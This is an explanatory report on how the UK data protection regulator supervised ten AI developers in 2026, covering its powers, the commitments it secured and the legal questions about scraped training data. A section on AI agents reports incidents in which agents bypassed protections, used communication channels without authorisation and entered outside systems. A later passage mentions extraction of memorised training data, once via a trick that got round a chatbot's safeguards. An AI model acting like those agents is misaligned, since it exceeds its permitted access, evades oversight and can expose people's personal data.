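# The UK ICO's use of supervision and commitments to regulate AI developers, and its reception in 2026

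## The UK data protection regulator, the law it applies and the powers it has

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates data protection in the UK, enforcing the law on how organisations use information about people. On 8 October 2026 it reported that ten large developers of foundation models, the broadly trained AI models behind chatbots and many other products, had changed how they handle personal data or had committed to do so. The ICO obtained this through two years of scrutiny, Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* for the news site The Next Web. It fined none of the developers and served no enforcement notices on them. *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*, from Privacy Laws & Business, reproduces a passage in which the ICO acknowledged at the same time that current training practices present technical challenges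 for compliance with UK law. Opinion on the result is divided partly because of this concession. Supporters see practical improvements in a field where the law fits badly, while critics ask why a regulator that can ban processing and impose very large fines accepted assurances instead. Much of the disagreement is about what those powers are and what legal force a promise to the ICO has.

### The regulator

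The office opened in 1984 as the Data Protection Registrar and became the ICO in 2001, according to the ICO's *A year in review*. For most of its history it was a corporation sole, with every power held by one person, the Information Commissioner. That ended on 30 September 2026, when the functions passed to a new Information Commission, whose executive and non-executive members take collective responsibility for decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created the new structure. The regulator's role, responsibilities and powers did not change, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Strictly, the announcement of 8 October came from the Commission, in its second week. Most commentators still write "ICO", and the regulator still uses the initials. The cover of its *AdTech 3.0*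 (2026), a November report on online advertising, bears the name "Information Commission's Office".

The change of structure came at a bad time. In February 2026 the ICO commissioned an independent investigation into the then Commissioner's conduct. The investigators upheld multiple allegations in June, and he resigned. On 26 November the responsible minister, Nandy, appointed the barrister Karon Monaghan KC to examine the wider conditions in which those events occurred, including the regulator's relationship with its sponsoring department (*Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance*, 2026). That review is not about the AI programme, but an interim chief executive and a new board must now hold ten of the biggest AI developers to their commitments. At the end of September the board had no permanent chair.

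The government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025) says the 2025 Act also gave the ICO a new principal objective for its data protection work and a list of matters to which it must have regard, including the promotion of innovation. Although the duty to have regard to innovation does not require the ICO to be lenient, it gives the regulator a statutory reason to consider how an order would affect a developer's products before making one.

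### Why data protection law reaches model training

The ICO regulates AI developers mainly under the UK GDPR, which the UK kept from EU law after Brexit, and the Data Protection Act 2018, which supplements it and contains most of the regulator's powers. Neither has a chapter on AI, but both apply because developers train foundation models on vast collections of text and images that contain information about people. Automated programs copied much of this material from the web (web scraping). "Processing" personal data includes collecting, storing and analysing it, and there is no general exemption for information that anyone can read online. The UK GDPR also covers a company with no UK office if it offers products to people in the UK and its processing relates to that offer. The ICO examined how these rules apply to AI in a five-part consultation that it opened in January 2024 and summed up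 in the *Information Commissioner's Office response to the consultation series on generative AI*.

An invented case illustrates the main concepts. A man names his sister, a teacher in Leeds, on a public web forum and mentions her epilepsy. A developer scrapes the forum and adds the post to its training data.

*Personal data* is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living individual. The post is therefore the sister's personal data as well as her brother's, although she did not write it. Whether someone is identifiable can depend on who has the data, a point the Court of Appeal considered in 2026 in a case about a cyber attack on the retailer DSG. *Data Matters* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Bevan Brittan, reports that the court held the test to be whether the organisation holding the data can identify the person, even if the attacker who stole it cannot. The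 case was not about AI, but on the same reasoning a developer could not avoid its duties merely because a thief would be unable to identify the people in its files.

The *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and it has the main legal responsibility. Here the controller is the developer, because it chose to scrape the forum and train a model on it. A cloud company that only stores the files on the developer's instructions is a *processor*, with narrower duties.

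Every controller needs a *lawful basis*, one of the grounds listed in Article 6 of the UK GDPR. Consent is one of them, but the developer has no contact with the sister and so no practical way to ask her. The law firm Edwin Coe reported in *The Law and AI* that the ICO considers *legitimate interests* the only basis available to a developer that trains on scraped personal data.

To rely on legitimate interests, a developer must pass a three-part test. First, it must identify a genuine and lawful interest, such as building a model that answers questions in English. Second, it must show that the data it collects is necessary for that purpose, which it cannot do if a smaller or cleaner collection would serve as well. Third, it must balance its interest against those of the people in the data, such as a teacher who is unlikely to expect her brother's post about her to end up in a commercial product.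 Developers record this reasoning in a legitimate interests assessment (LIA). Since February 2026 the law has also contained a basis with no balancing step, called "recognised legitimate interests", but the purposes Bevan Brittan lists for it, such as national security, crime prevention and safeguarding, do not include training a general commercial model.

The mention of epilepsy brings in a stricter rule because health information is *special category data*, as is information about ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits the use of such data unless the controller also meets one of a set of extra conditions. The developer in the example would need to meet one of them to use that one sentence in the post. In *Mind the gap*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Jameson finds that none of the conditions in the parallel EU article applies neatly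 to model development.

The right of *access* lets the sister ask the developer whether its training data includes information about her and obtain a copy. The right to *erasure* would let her have the post deleted from the training set on certain grounds. If she *objects*, the developer must stop using her data unless it can show compelling reasons that override her interests. The right to object is important here because it applies to processing based on legitimate interests. *Artificial intelligence*, the law firm Osborne Clarke's account of the ICO's conclusions from the consultation, reports the regulator's concern that developers were often ignoring such requests.

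### The formal powers, from questions to fines

The mildest formal power is the *information notice*. Under section 142 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, the ICO can require a controller to supply any information the ICO reasonably needs for its functions. It can do this without suspecting a breach, but it generally needs such a suspicion before it can demand information from anyone else. A developer that declined to describe its data sources during supervision could therefore receive a notice without becoming the target of an investigation. The 2025 Act extended the power to cover particular documents. The law firm Magrath's *Data Use and Access Act 2025* gives 20 August 2025 as the start date for this change.

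An *assessment notice* is a compulsory audit. The controller must let the ICO examine how it complies, which can include giving access to documents, equipment or other material, according to draft guidance in the ICO's *The infringements of UK GDPR and DPA 2018*. For a foundation model, the auditors might inspect the filters meant to keep health records out of the training set instead of reading a description of them. Since 5 February 2026, the ICO has also been able to require a company to commission a report from a person the ICO has approved. That could matter for AI in particular, because a regulator with few machine-learning engineers can have an outside specialist test a developer's claims.

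The other addition of February 2026 is the *interview notice*, under section 100 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. It lets the ICO compel a company's current or former staff, or its managers, to attend and answer questions. Unlike the two notices above, it requires the ICO to already suspect that the company has broken the law, and the notice must indicate the nature of the suspected failure. Witnesses do not have to disclose legal advice on data protection, and they have some protection against incriminating themselves. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives a materially false answer commits an offence. An appeal suspends the interview unless the ICO gives reasons for urgency, in which case it can require attendance after 24 hours.

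The ICO uses those powers to establish facts and the remaining three to respond to a breach. A *reprimand*, under Article 58 of the UK GDPR, is a formal finding that an organisation has infringed the law. It orders no payment, and its effect comes from publicity and from being on the organisation's record. For example, the ICO reprimanded the Post Office after its communications team mistakenly published the personal data of postmasters who had sued over the Horizon IT scandal. Bevan Brittan also describes this case.

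An *enforcement notice* is a binding order. Under sections 149 and 150 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, the ICO can issue one only if it is satisfied that the controller has failed or is failing to comply. It must state the failure and its reasons, and consider whether anyone has suffered or is likely to suffer damage or distress. The notice can require the controller to take specified steps or to stop doing something. It can ban all processing of personal data, or only the processing of one kind of data or for one purpose. A notice could therefore forbid a developer to train on scraped health forums without restricting the rest of its business. The requirements must be appropriate for remedying the failure, so the ICO cannot use a notice to require unrelated improvements.

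Such an order may take a long time to take effect. The deadline for complying cannot fall before the appeal period ends, and a company that appeals need not comply until the case is over. As with interviews, the ICO can override this by declaring a requirement urgent, but it must still give at least 24 hours' notice. Otherwise, a well-funded developer can continue a contested practice while the tribunal considers it.

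At the top of the scale is the *penalty notice*, a fine. The ICO must first give notice of its intention. The upper limit in section 157 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* is £17.5 million or 4% of the whole undertaking's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and it covers breaches of the basic principles, of the lawful-basis rules and of people's rights. For a company with a turnover of £10 billion:

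4% × £10 billion = £400 million

The higher-tier maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is greater, so a company with a turnover of £10 billion could be fined up to £400 million. The two figures are equal at a turnover of £437.5 million, and below that even a start-up with hardly any revenue faces a theoretical maximum of £17.5 million. A lower tier, £8.7 million or 2%, applies to breaches of duties such as record-keeping and advance risk assessment, and its limit for the £10 billion company would be £200 million. Failure to comply with an information, assessment, interview or enforcement notice falls in the higher tier.

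Actual fines are far below these maximums. The largest in Bevan Brittan's round-up of early 2026 is £14.47 million, for Reddit's failures over children's data. When setting a fine, the ICO must consider, among other factors, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently and how far it cooperated. A developer that engages willingly with supervision therefore also strengthens its case for a lower fine in any later enforcement action.

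### What legal force a commitment has

None of these powers provides for commitments. Sections 149 to 153 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* cover what the ICO may order in an enforcement notice, when the recipient must comply, and how the ICO may cancel or vary the notice. Sections 155 to 159 cover penalties. Neither group lets the ICO accept an undertaking from a company and then enforce it. Section 155 allows fines only for specified failures to comply with data protection law, failure to comply with one of the notices, and failure in a duty connected with a report by an approved person. The list does not include breaking a promise to the regulator. Ministers can extend it by regulations, but only to other failures to comply with data protection legislation.

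Under the Competition Act 1998, the UK's competition authority can formally accept commitments from a company under investigation and go to court if the company fails to keep them. The ICO has no equivalent statutory power. It took signed undertakings from Google in 2015 over its privacy policy and from WhatsApp in 2018 over sharing data with Facebook, but these relied on the prospect of formal action. The settlement procedure in the ICO's recent draft enforcement guidance does not provide such a power either, because it is part of the formal investigation process.

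A commitment that a developer gives under supervision is therefore not binding in itself, and the consequences of breaking it depend on what the developer promised. If it promised to answer access requests properly, which the law already requires, the ICO can issue an enforcement notice or a fine for the underlying breach, but must prove that breach from scratch. Other promises may go further than the law clearly requires. Apple, according to Privacy Laws & Business, told the ICO that it would add details of its exclusion filters to its legitimate interests assessment. If a company broke a promise like this, the ICO would have to argue that the general duties of transparency and accountability required the same thing, and the company could dispute that on appeal.

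The promise would still matter in such a dispute. Intention is one of the factors in setting a fine, and a developer that broke a written promise to the regulator would struggle to present the failure as an oversight. If a company describes a promised change in its public privacy notice and the description is false, that may itself breach the transparency rules. The ICO can also move from persuasion to an enforcement notice at any time, provided it can identify a failure to comply with data protection law, and disobeying the notice carries the higher maximum fine.

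People whose data was used in training have less to rely on. Under Article 78 of the UK GDPR, which the site Eduverse reprints in *Enforcement, remedies and penalties*, a person can go to court against a legally binding decision of the regulator that concerns them. An informal commitment between the ICO and a developer is hard to describe as such a decision. The teacher in Leeds could still sue the developer for breaking data protection law, but she could not enforce its promise to the ICO.

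## How ten AI developers came to change their practices, 2023 to October 2026

The ICO announced the commitments in October 2026, after three and a half years of contact with AI developers, only the last part of which was organised supervision. Stan writes of two years of scrutiny, which would have begun in autumn 2024, but also reports that the ICO set up its programme for supervising foundation model developers in 2025. These dates can both be right, since by autumn 2024 the ICO had already spent most of a year consulting on generative AI and had just finished several months of talks with Meta about training on users' posts. The programme ran for at most about 21 months before the announcement, or 16 if it began with the strategy that the ICO published in June 2025.

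### The first questions and the 2024 consultation

The ICO took its first public step in April 2023, when it published eight questions for organisations that develop or use generative AI. This was four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and within days of an order from Italy's data protection authority that temporarily blocked the service there. Three of the questions concerned an organisation's lawful basis for processing personal data, whether it was a controller, joint controller or processor, and whether it had assessed the risks in advance. The other five concerned transparency, security, limits on unnecessary processing, requests from people exercising their rights, and decisions made without human involvement.

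Organisations were meant to ask themselves these questions and did not have to send in answers. The ICO warned that it would ask developers the same questions and act against those that ignored the law. But the questions restated general duties, and a developer could reasonably reply that it did not know how those duties applied to a model trained on a large part of the public web. For example, it might not know whether each stage of development needed a separate justification, or how to honour an erasure request after training.

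The ICO opened a five-part consultation on generative AI in January 2024. Each part gave its initial analysis and the position on which it wanted comments, according to the ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024). The first part covered the lawful basis for training on scraped data. In February the ICO asked how specifically a developer must define its purpose at each stage of a model's life, and in April it asked how accurate training data and outputs have to be. The fourth part, in May, covered people's rights. The last, that summer, covered who is the controller when one company builds a product on another company's model.

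The exercise drew more than 200 responses. Almond (2024), the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk, summarised the outcome that December in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*. The ICO had refined its position on two of the five topics, the lawful basis for scraping and how to build individual rights into models. It had also found "a serious lack of transparency" in the industry, especially about training data, and the responses indicated that this was damaging public trust. Almond called on developers to start telling people how they used their information.

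That finding explains much of what the ICO later asked for. People who don't know that a developer holds their data cannot object to its use or ask for a copy, so their other rights depend on transparency. But the finding was about the industry in general, and developers could choose not to reply to the consultation or to say little about their data sources. The ICO therefore had to ask individual companies what they did with personal data.

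### Meta's plan to train on users' posts

In spring 2024 Meta told Facebook and Instagram users in the UK and the EU that it would soon use their public posts and photos to train its AI models. It relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis, so it had to let people object. Critics complained that the objection form was hard to find and that it asked users to give reasons.

The ICO passed on concerns from UK users and asked Meta to pause its plan to train on their posts. Meta did so in June, when it also suspended the plan in the EU at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator there. Over the summer, Meta simplified the objection form and gave people longer to use it. On 13 September it announced that it would go ahead in the UK, using public material from adults' accounts but not private messages. Training on EU users' posts did not begin until May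 2025.

The ICO said publicly that it had not given regulatory approval to Meta's revised plan, that Meta remained responsible for showing that it complied with the law, and that it would monitor what happened next. The ICO could therefore still take formal action later, but users had no ruling on whether legitimate interests could justify the training.

Industry took the statement as encouragement. techUK's *Announcement on generative AI training* (2024), published the same day, presented the outcome as the British approach to AI regulation working in practice. It credited a clear opt-out for users and "detailed and constructive engagement", while accepting that legal uncertainties remained. As the trade association for UK technology companies, techUK has an interest in this kind of regulation, but its description of the method is accurate. The ICO had raised concerns informally, and the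 company had changed its approach without abandoning the project.

A week later, LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, stopped using UK members' data to train generative AI after the ICO raised concerns. The setting that allowed this use had been on by default. LinkedIn resumed the training in November 2025 and offered an opt-out.

In both cases the people affected had accounts with the company. Meta could notify its users inside its apps, and they could fill in a form. Neither is possible for someone like the teacher in Leeds, whose information reached a developer through a forum post her brother wrote. Meta and LinkedIn had also announced or visibly introduced what they were doing, which gave the ICO something specific to object to. Most training on scraped data happens without an announcement.

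### From a strategy to a supervision programme

The ICO turned this case-by-case contact into a plan in June 2025, when it launched its *Artificial intelligence and biometrics strategy*, titled *Preventing harm, promoting trust*. It undertook to secure public confidence in foundation models by working with developers to ensure they used people's information responsibly and lawfully in training. According to the law firm Wiggin, this involved obtaining assurances that developers sufficiently safeguarded personal information in training data, setting clear expectations, and taking action where unlawful training created risks.

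An assurance here is a developer's account of its safeguards, given to satisfy the regulator that they are adequate. It is weaker than an audit, in which the regulator examines the safeguards itself. Mondaq's *UK Information Commissioner's Office launches AI and biometrics strategy* notes that the ICO planned formal audits only for police forces, whose use of facial recognition the strategy also covered. The ICO kept its formal powers in reserve for organisations that used personal information recklessly or tried to avoid their responsibilities. So from the outset it intended to base its treatment of developers on how they behaved towards it as well as what they did with data.

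The ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026), published in March, reported that the ICO was engaging with eleven major developers. It was gathering evidence about how they approached compliance and seeking assurances about the steps they were taking. Where a developer's answers fell short, the next stage was for the developer to change its practices or commit to doing so, and the ICO would then monitor this.

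Ministers were meanwhile pressing the regulator to help the economy grow. In January 2026 the Technology Secretary and the Business Secretary wrote jointly to the Information Commissioner, asking him to build on earlier growth commitments and publish a plan for "safe AI-powered innovation" by the end of May. The ICO (2026) replied on 29 May, reporting its progress under the 2025 strategy and setting out a programme for the next year. It promised a code of practice on AI, guidance on AI agents, support for consumers as AI services become more personalised, and a new AI strategy. In its annual report for 2025/26, the ICO also discusses the 2025 strategy under innovation and growth, in the chapter *Objective 2*. There it describes its practice of assessing, before it acts, whether its plans would be proportionate and not unduly burdensome for those it regulates.

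The ICO had committed to seeking assurances seven months before the letter, and had dealt with Meta in much the same way a year before that, so the letter is not enough to conclude that ministers chose the method. It suggests that an informal programme with cooperative companies suited the government, and that a long dispute with several of the largest investors in AI would not have.

### Why eleven companies, and why one dropped out

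Supervising a few developers can affect many products. According to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026), relatively few foundation models underlie most AI tools, so a bank's customer service assistant and a school's homework tool may both run on the same one. A change in how one developer filters its training data can therefore reach thousands of organisations that had no control over the training.

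The ICO selected the eleven companies by three criteria, which Stan lists as risk of breaking the rules, share of the UK market and use of higher-risk training data. Selection was therefore not an accusation, since a company could qualify largely because many people in the UK used its products.

The criteria produced a mixed group. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among the largest companies in the world, and several of them hold huge amounts of customer data. OpenAI and Anthropic are best known for chatbots. Cohere, from Canada, sells mainly to businesses, and DeepSeek is Chinese. Stability AI, based in London, makes image generators, so its training data includes pictures of people as well as text about them. Market share alone would hardly have put Cohere, DeepSeek and Stability AI on the same list as Google, so the other two criteria presumably counted for more for them.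 The list leaves out Mistral, the leading French developer.

The eleventh company was X.AI, Elon Musk's AI business. The ICO paused its supervision of X.AI after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot, and the investigation was still open in October 2026. Supervision and investigation are hard to run at the same time. A supervised company has reason to be frank about its weak points, since the worst likely result is a request to fix them. Once it faces a possible fine, its lawyers will want to check every answer, and it could later dispute the regulator's use of information it gave during supervision.

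All ten companies that stayed in the programme made or promised changes, but the October result excludes X.AI, the only case the ICO considered serious enough for formal action. The result therefore shows what supervision can obtain from companies willing to take part, and is a poor guide to what it would obtain from a company that refused.

### The announcement of 8 October 2026

The ICO published its results in *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development: our work to create regulatory certainty*, which describes the programme and gives the regulator's positions on several disputed points of law. The ICO named the ten companies and said each had made changes or committed to make them. According to DIGIT, the changes included plainer explanations of how developers use personal data, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and stricter checks on safeguards.

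There is much less detail about individual companies. Privacy Laws & Business describes specific changes at two of the ten, Anthropic and Apple. DIGIT, Stan and Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, name all ten but don't attribute specific changes to any of them. None of the four sources gives a deadline for any company. In the table below, a dash means that these sources contain no information specific to that company. The entries for Meta and Microsoft concern the 2024 episodes, which came before the programme.

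| Developer | Best-known models | Change made | Change promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova | – | – |
| Anthropic | Claude | Updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain the separate purposes for which it processes personal data while developing models | – |
| Apple | Apple Intelligence | – | Add the purposes of processing training data, its safety measures and its exclusion filters to its privacy documentation and LIA |
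| Cohere | Command | – | – |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | – | – |
| Google | Gemini | – | – |
| Meta | Llama | In 2024: a simpler objection form and a longer period to object | – |
| Microsoft | Phi | In 2024: LinkedIn suspended training on UK members' data, resuming in 2025 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT | – | – |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion | – | – |

Anthropic changed its policy for people who have never used its products. The policy now distinguishes the purposes for which the company uses personal data at different stages of development. It covers a teacher in Leeds who has never opened Claude, for example, if her brother's post about her epilepsy is in the training data. Teaching a model general English and testing whether it reveals private information are different purposes, and she needs to know which of them involves her data to decide whether to object. She would still have to make an access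 request to find out whether the post is in the data set.

Apple had only promised to describe its purposes and safeguards in more detail. It mentioned exclusion filters, which remove certain material before training, but it was already using such filters. In 2024 it had said that it removed items such as credit card and social security numbers from its public web training data. On the available description, Apple undertook to explain and justify its safeguards more fully, but not necessarily to strengthen them. This could still have practical effects, because a company that has to write down what its filters exclude may discover that they miss something, such as health information in an ordinary sentence.

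Both examples are changes to documents, and they respond to the complaint about transparency from the 2024 consultation. Neither is reported to have changed what data a developer collects or keeps. The other categories in the announcement could affect the data itself. A better mechanism for exercising rights might let people remove their data from future training sets, and a tougher assessment might lead a developer to drop a risky source. Without company-level detail, outsiders cannot tell which developers made such changes.

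It is equally hard to tell how much the companies had finished and how much they had only promised. Privacy Laws & Business lists eight companies, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, that "have made changes", but its opening sentence says more loosely that all ten had made changes or committed to make them. Stan's article has the same inconsistency. Its summary line says the developers "have changed" their handling of data, but its first sentence includes commitments. The looser wording is safer because it would be true whether nine companies had completed their changes or only one had.

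Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said the engagement had "secured real commitments" that would help people understand and control how companies use their data. The ICO is monitoring progress against those commitments. Poireault reports that it intends to keep working with developers that engage constructively and to intervene where organisations expose people to avoidable harm or go ahead without adequate safeguards. This is the approach set out in the 2025 strategy, but the companies have now told the ICO in some detail what they will do.

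The ICO named as one of its next priorities the growing personalisation of consumer chatbots, both general-purpose ones and those that people use for role-play or companionship. A companion chatbot may store months of intimate conversation, so the concern is less about the data a developer scraped from the web than about the data its product later collects from users.

### Enquiries about AI agents

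On the same day, the ICO disclosed that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models. The enquiries concerned recent testing and deployment of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks and use tools such as web browsers with little human oversight. The ICO had said in its 2025 strategy that it would examine agents with industry, but a series of reported incidents prompted these enquiries. In those incidents, some agents had bypassed protections, used communication channels without authorisation and gained access to outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models and data sets.

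DIGIT's account of the announcement lists this conduct and the four organisations without linking any of the conduct to a particular organisation, so an organisation may be named even though its agents did none of these things. The AI Security Institute, for example, is there as a tester and not as a seller of AI products. OpenAI has itself called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". An enquiry is a much earlier step than an investigation. The regulator asks what happened, and it may conclude that data protection law did not apply at all.

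Unauthorised access by an agent becomes a data protection matter if the system it enters holds personal data. The UK GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data secure. Unauthorised access to that data can be a personal data breach, which the controller must normally report to the ICO within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent is involved, because one organisation may have trained the model, another may have given the agent its task, and a third may run the system it entered. The agent may also have entered that system without being told to. Nevinson said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance", which rules out the defence that the software acted by itself but does not settle which organisation was the controller.

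This also connects to the earlier work on training data. Poireault reports the ICO's concern that researchers have increasingly shown how to extract training data from finished models, and that data taken from the internet can include email signatures, passwords and the keys that programs use to connect to online services. An attacker who extracts a working password could use it to break into another system. Careless filtering at the start of development can therefore create a security problem years later for people and organisations that never dealt with the developer.

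Three of the ten companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, appeared in the same announcement as having agreed to improve their practices and as facing new enquiries about agents. Their commitments covered foundation models. The ICO has so far asked them questions about agents, as it first did about training data. It also opened a six-week call for evidence on agents to inform guidance and a statutory code of practice.

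## What the ICO expects of developers and where the law does not fit

The report accompanying the October announcement covers five legal questions, which Jameson lists as transparency, lawful basis, people's rights, models and personal data, and special category data. The ICO had already set out views on these subjects in December 2024, at the end of its consultation on generative AI, and those views are still the fullest guide to what it expects.

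Companies that offer their models in the EU also have to satisfy regulators there. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues common guidance for the EU's data protection authorities, has addressed many of the same issues as the ICO in two documents. It adopted Opinion 28/2024, on AI models, in December 2024. The DPC had asked for guidance so that authorities across Europe would treat generative AI alike, according to RPC's *Developing responsible GenAI*. The second, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), is a draft on which the EDPB took comments until 30 October. Neither binds the ICO, but the UK and EU versions of the GDPR still share most of their wording. Jameson finds that the two regulators broadly agree but differ in practical detail, in the documents they want from developers and in their treatment of special category data.

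All five questions arise from the forum post about the teacher in Leeds and her epilepsy.

### Transparency

Under Article 14 of the UK GDPR, a company that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must tell that person what kinds of data it holds, where it got them and why it is using them. No developer can write to everyone who appears in billions of scraped pages. Article 14 exempts a company when informing people individually is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the company must then protect them in other ways, including by publishing the information.

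Osborne Clarke reports that in 2024 the ICO wanted developers to give explicit, clear and accessible information about scraping and their models' purposes, and that it warned transparency could become an area for enforcement. Almond suggested that developers give enough detail for people and publishers to understand what had been collected. A notice that refers only to "publicly available sources" would not be specific enough.

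Anthropic's revised notice for non-users indicates what the ICO now accepts as an improvement. A developer that wants to satisfy the ICO should therefore be able to produce a notice for people who have never used its products that states a purpose for each stage of development.

The EDPB's draft is more specific about sources. A developer that relies on the exception should state publicly and precisely where the data came from and describe its crawler, the program that collected the pages. If it cannot list every source, it should list as many as possible, describe the types it has left out and give reasons. The EDPB recommends a searchable list of domain names and web addresses, with collection dates.

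It also limits the exception. The developer must look at the data set as a whole and weigh the effort of informing people against the effect on them of not knowing. In one of the EDPB's examples, a developer collects material up to 20 years old, from many sites, about people it cannot contact, and a public notice is enough. In another, the developer collects posts from a closed group of 5,000 people whose names and e-mail addresses it has, and it must inform each of them.

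The teacher falls under the first example. A searchable list would let her find out that the developer had scraped the forum, which is more than most notices offer, but she would still have to know that her brother had written about her there.

### Lawful basis

Like the ICO, the EDPB expects a developer that scrapes the web to rely on legitimate interests. It does not count putting information on an open web page as consent to scraping, or a website's failure to use robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid.

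In 2024, the ICO changed its position mainly on necessity, the second part of the legitimate interests test. At the start of the consultation, it was inclined to accept that developers could not get enough data without large-scale scraping. Respondents pointed to alternatives, such as publishers that collect personal data openly and license it. The ICO concluded that developers must demonstrate why they need to scrape. It also warned that they would struggle with the balancing test if people did not know about the processing, and that people do not necessarily expect a practice just because it is common in the industry.

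The EDPB asks whether an equally effective and less intrusive method exists. It mentions narrower collection criteria, synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) and pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. This question is harder to answer for a general-purpose model, because its developer may not know what customers will use it for. The EDPB says the developer should state the objective of the development, including whether it is commercial or scientific and whether the model is for internal or external use. This requirement is easy to meet, because a company that only has to say it is building a commercial general-purpose model can justify collecting almost any text as useful for that purpose. Most of the protection then has to come from the balancing test.

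The EDPB gives one example in which the balancing test "may generally be considered as met". The developer of a text model uses only freely accessible sources in which people have manifestly made the content public themselves. It also respects copyright objections, limits memorisation, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources. A company that collects voice recordings to build a voice generator without extra safeguards fails the test. These safeguards must go beyond what the law already requires, so answering access requests on time does not count in a developer's favour.

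Apple's promised additions to its legitimate interests assessment suggest that the ICO wants that document to describe actual safeguards in enough detail for someone to question them.

The developer has a weaker case here than in the EDPB's favourable example because the teacher did not publish the post herself. The EDPB's rule of thumb is that people can more reasonably expect reuse of what they have made public themselves. If the forum also used robots.txt or a CAPTCHA to keep crawlers out, she would have even less reason to expect reuse. The developer's best argument is that the harm to her is small if the developer removes the sentence before training or stops the model from repeating it.

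### Why filters miss personal data

A developer can remove personal data at several points, and some gets through at each of them.

The developer first chooses its sources, and can exclude patient forums, children's sites and social networks that require a login. The general forum where the brother posted would probably stay in, because most of its content is about football or car repairs. Excluding sources is harder with a crawler that follows every link it finds. The EDPB notes that such untargeted scraping increases the risk that the developer knows little about what it has collected.

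After collecting data, the developer can search it for items with a recognisable format, such as telephone numbers and payment card numbers. This works well for what engineers call personally identifiable information. The ICO complained in 2024 that many organisations concentrated on that category, although the legal definition of personal data is much wider. For example, a statement that a named teacher has epilepsy is personal data but has no distinctive format.

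The developer can then use another model to classify each passage by its meaning. To catch the brother's post, this classifier must detect both that the passage describes a health condition and that the condition belongs to an identifiable private individual. Deleting every page that contains "epilepsy" would remove encyclopaedia entries and medical advice but miss a post saying that his sister has had no seizures since March and can drive again.

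Scale makes even a good classifier inadequate. Suppose, as an invented example, that a data set has 1 billion documents and that one in 1,000 contains health information about an identifiable person. If the classifier finds 99% of them:

1,000,000 sensitive documents × 1% missed = 10,000 documents left in

If the classifier also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents, the developer loses almost 10 million of them. A stricter classifier would miss fewer harmful documents but discard more harmless ones.

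The EDPB accepts that special category data will probably remain despite a developer's measures, and that a developer often cannot tell until after scraping whether it has collected any. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the draft for being candid about this, but criticises it for imposing requirements that do not always take these limits into account. An instruction to delete sensitive data "immediately after the collection or as soon as it is identified" does little about the 10,000 documents that nobody has identified.

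### Whether a trained model contains personal data

If a finished model contains the teacher's personal data, storing the model, copying it or offering it for download also counts as processing her data. Her right to erasure could extend to the model, and a company that downloads it may take on duties towards her. If the model contains none of her data, her rights against the developer cover only the training set and any output about her.

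To train a language model, a developer has it predict each next word or part of a word in a piece of text, then adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to make the right answer slightly more likely. Billions of these adjustments accumulate in the same parameters, and the model does not store the forum post in a separate file. Most adjustments leave only general patterns, such as how English sentences are structured. But the model can also learn a passage so well that, given the opening words, it predicts the rest exactly. Researchers call this memorisation, and they call recovering the passage from the model extraction.

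Models cannot memorise everything. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They measured this on fairly small models. If it holds for one with 8 billion parameters:

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

A training set of 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes up roughly 60,000 gigabytes, so a model could retain at most a tiny fraction of it word for word. Repetition strongly influences which text is retained. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. The EDPB therefore includes deduplication, the removal of repeated text, among its recommended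 safeguards.

Models can also memorise text that is rare in their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues obtained a real person's name, e-mail address, telephone number and postal address from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They also showed that it had memorised some sequences that appeared in only one document.

More recent work has shown that the safeguards on commercial products can fail. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four chatbots the opening of a book, repeatedly asked them to continue, and measured how much of the book they reproduced in long, nearly verbatim passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, both without any trick to get round their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%,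 but only with such a trick. GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%. All four models date from 2025, and the web contains countless copies and quotations of that novel, so the percentages are a poor guide to the chance of recovering a single forum post. They do rule out the argument that a model keeps only general patterns.

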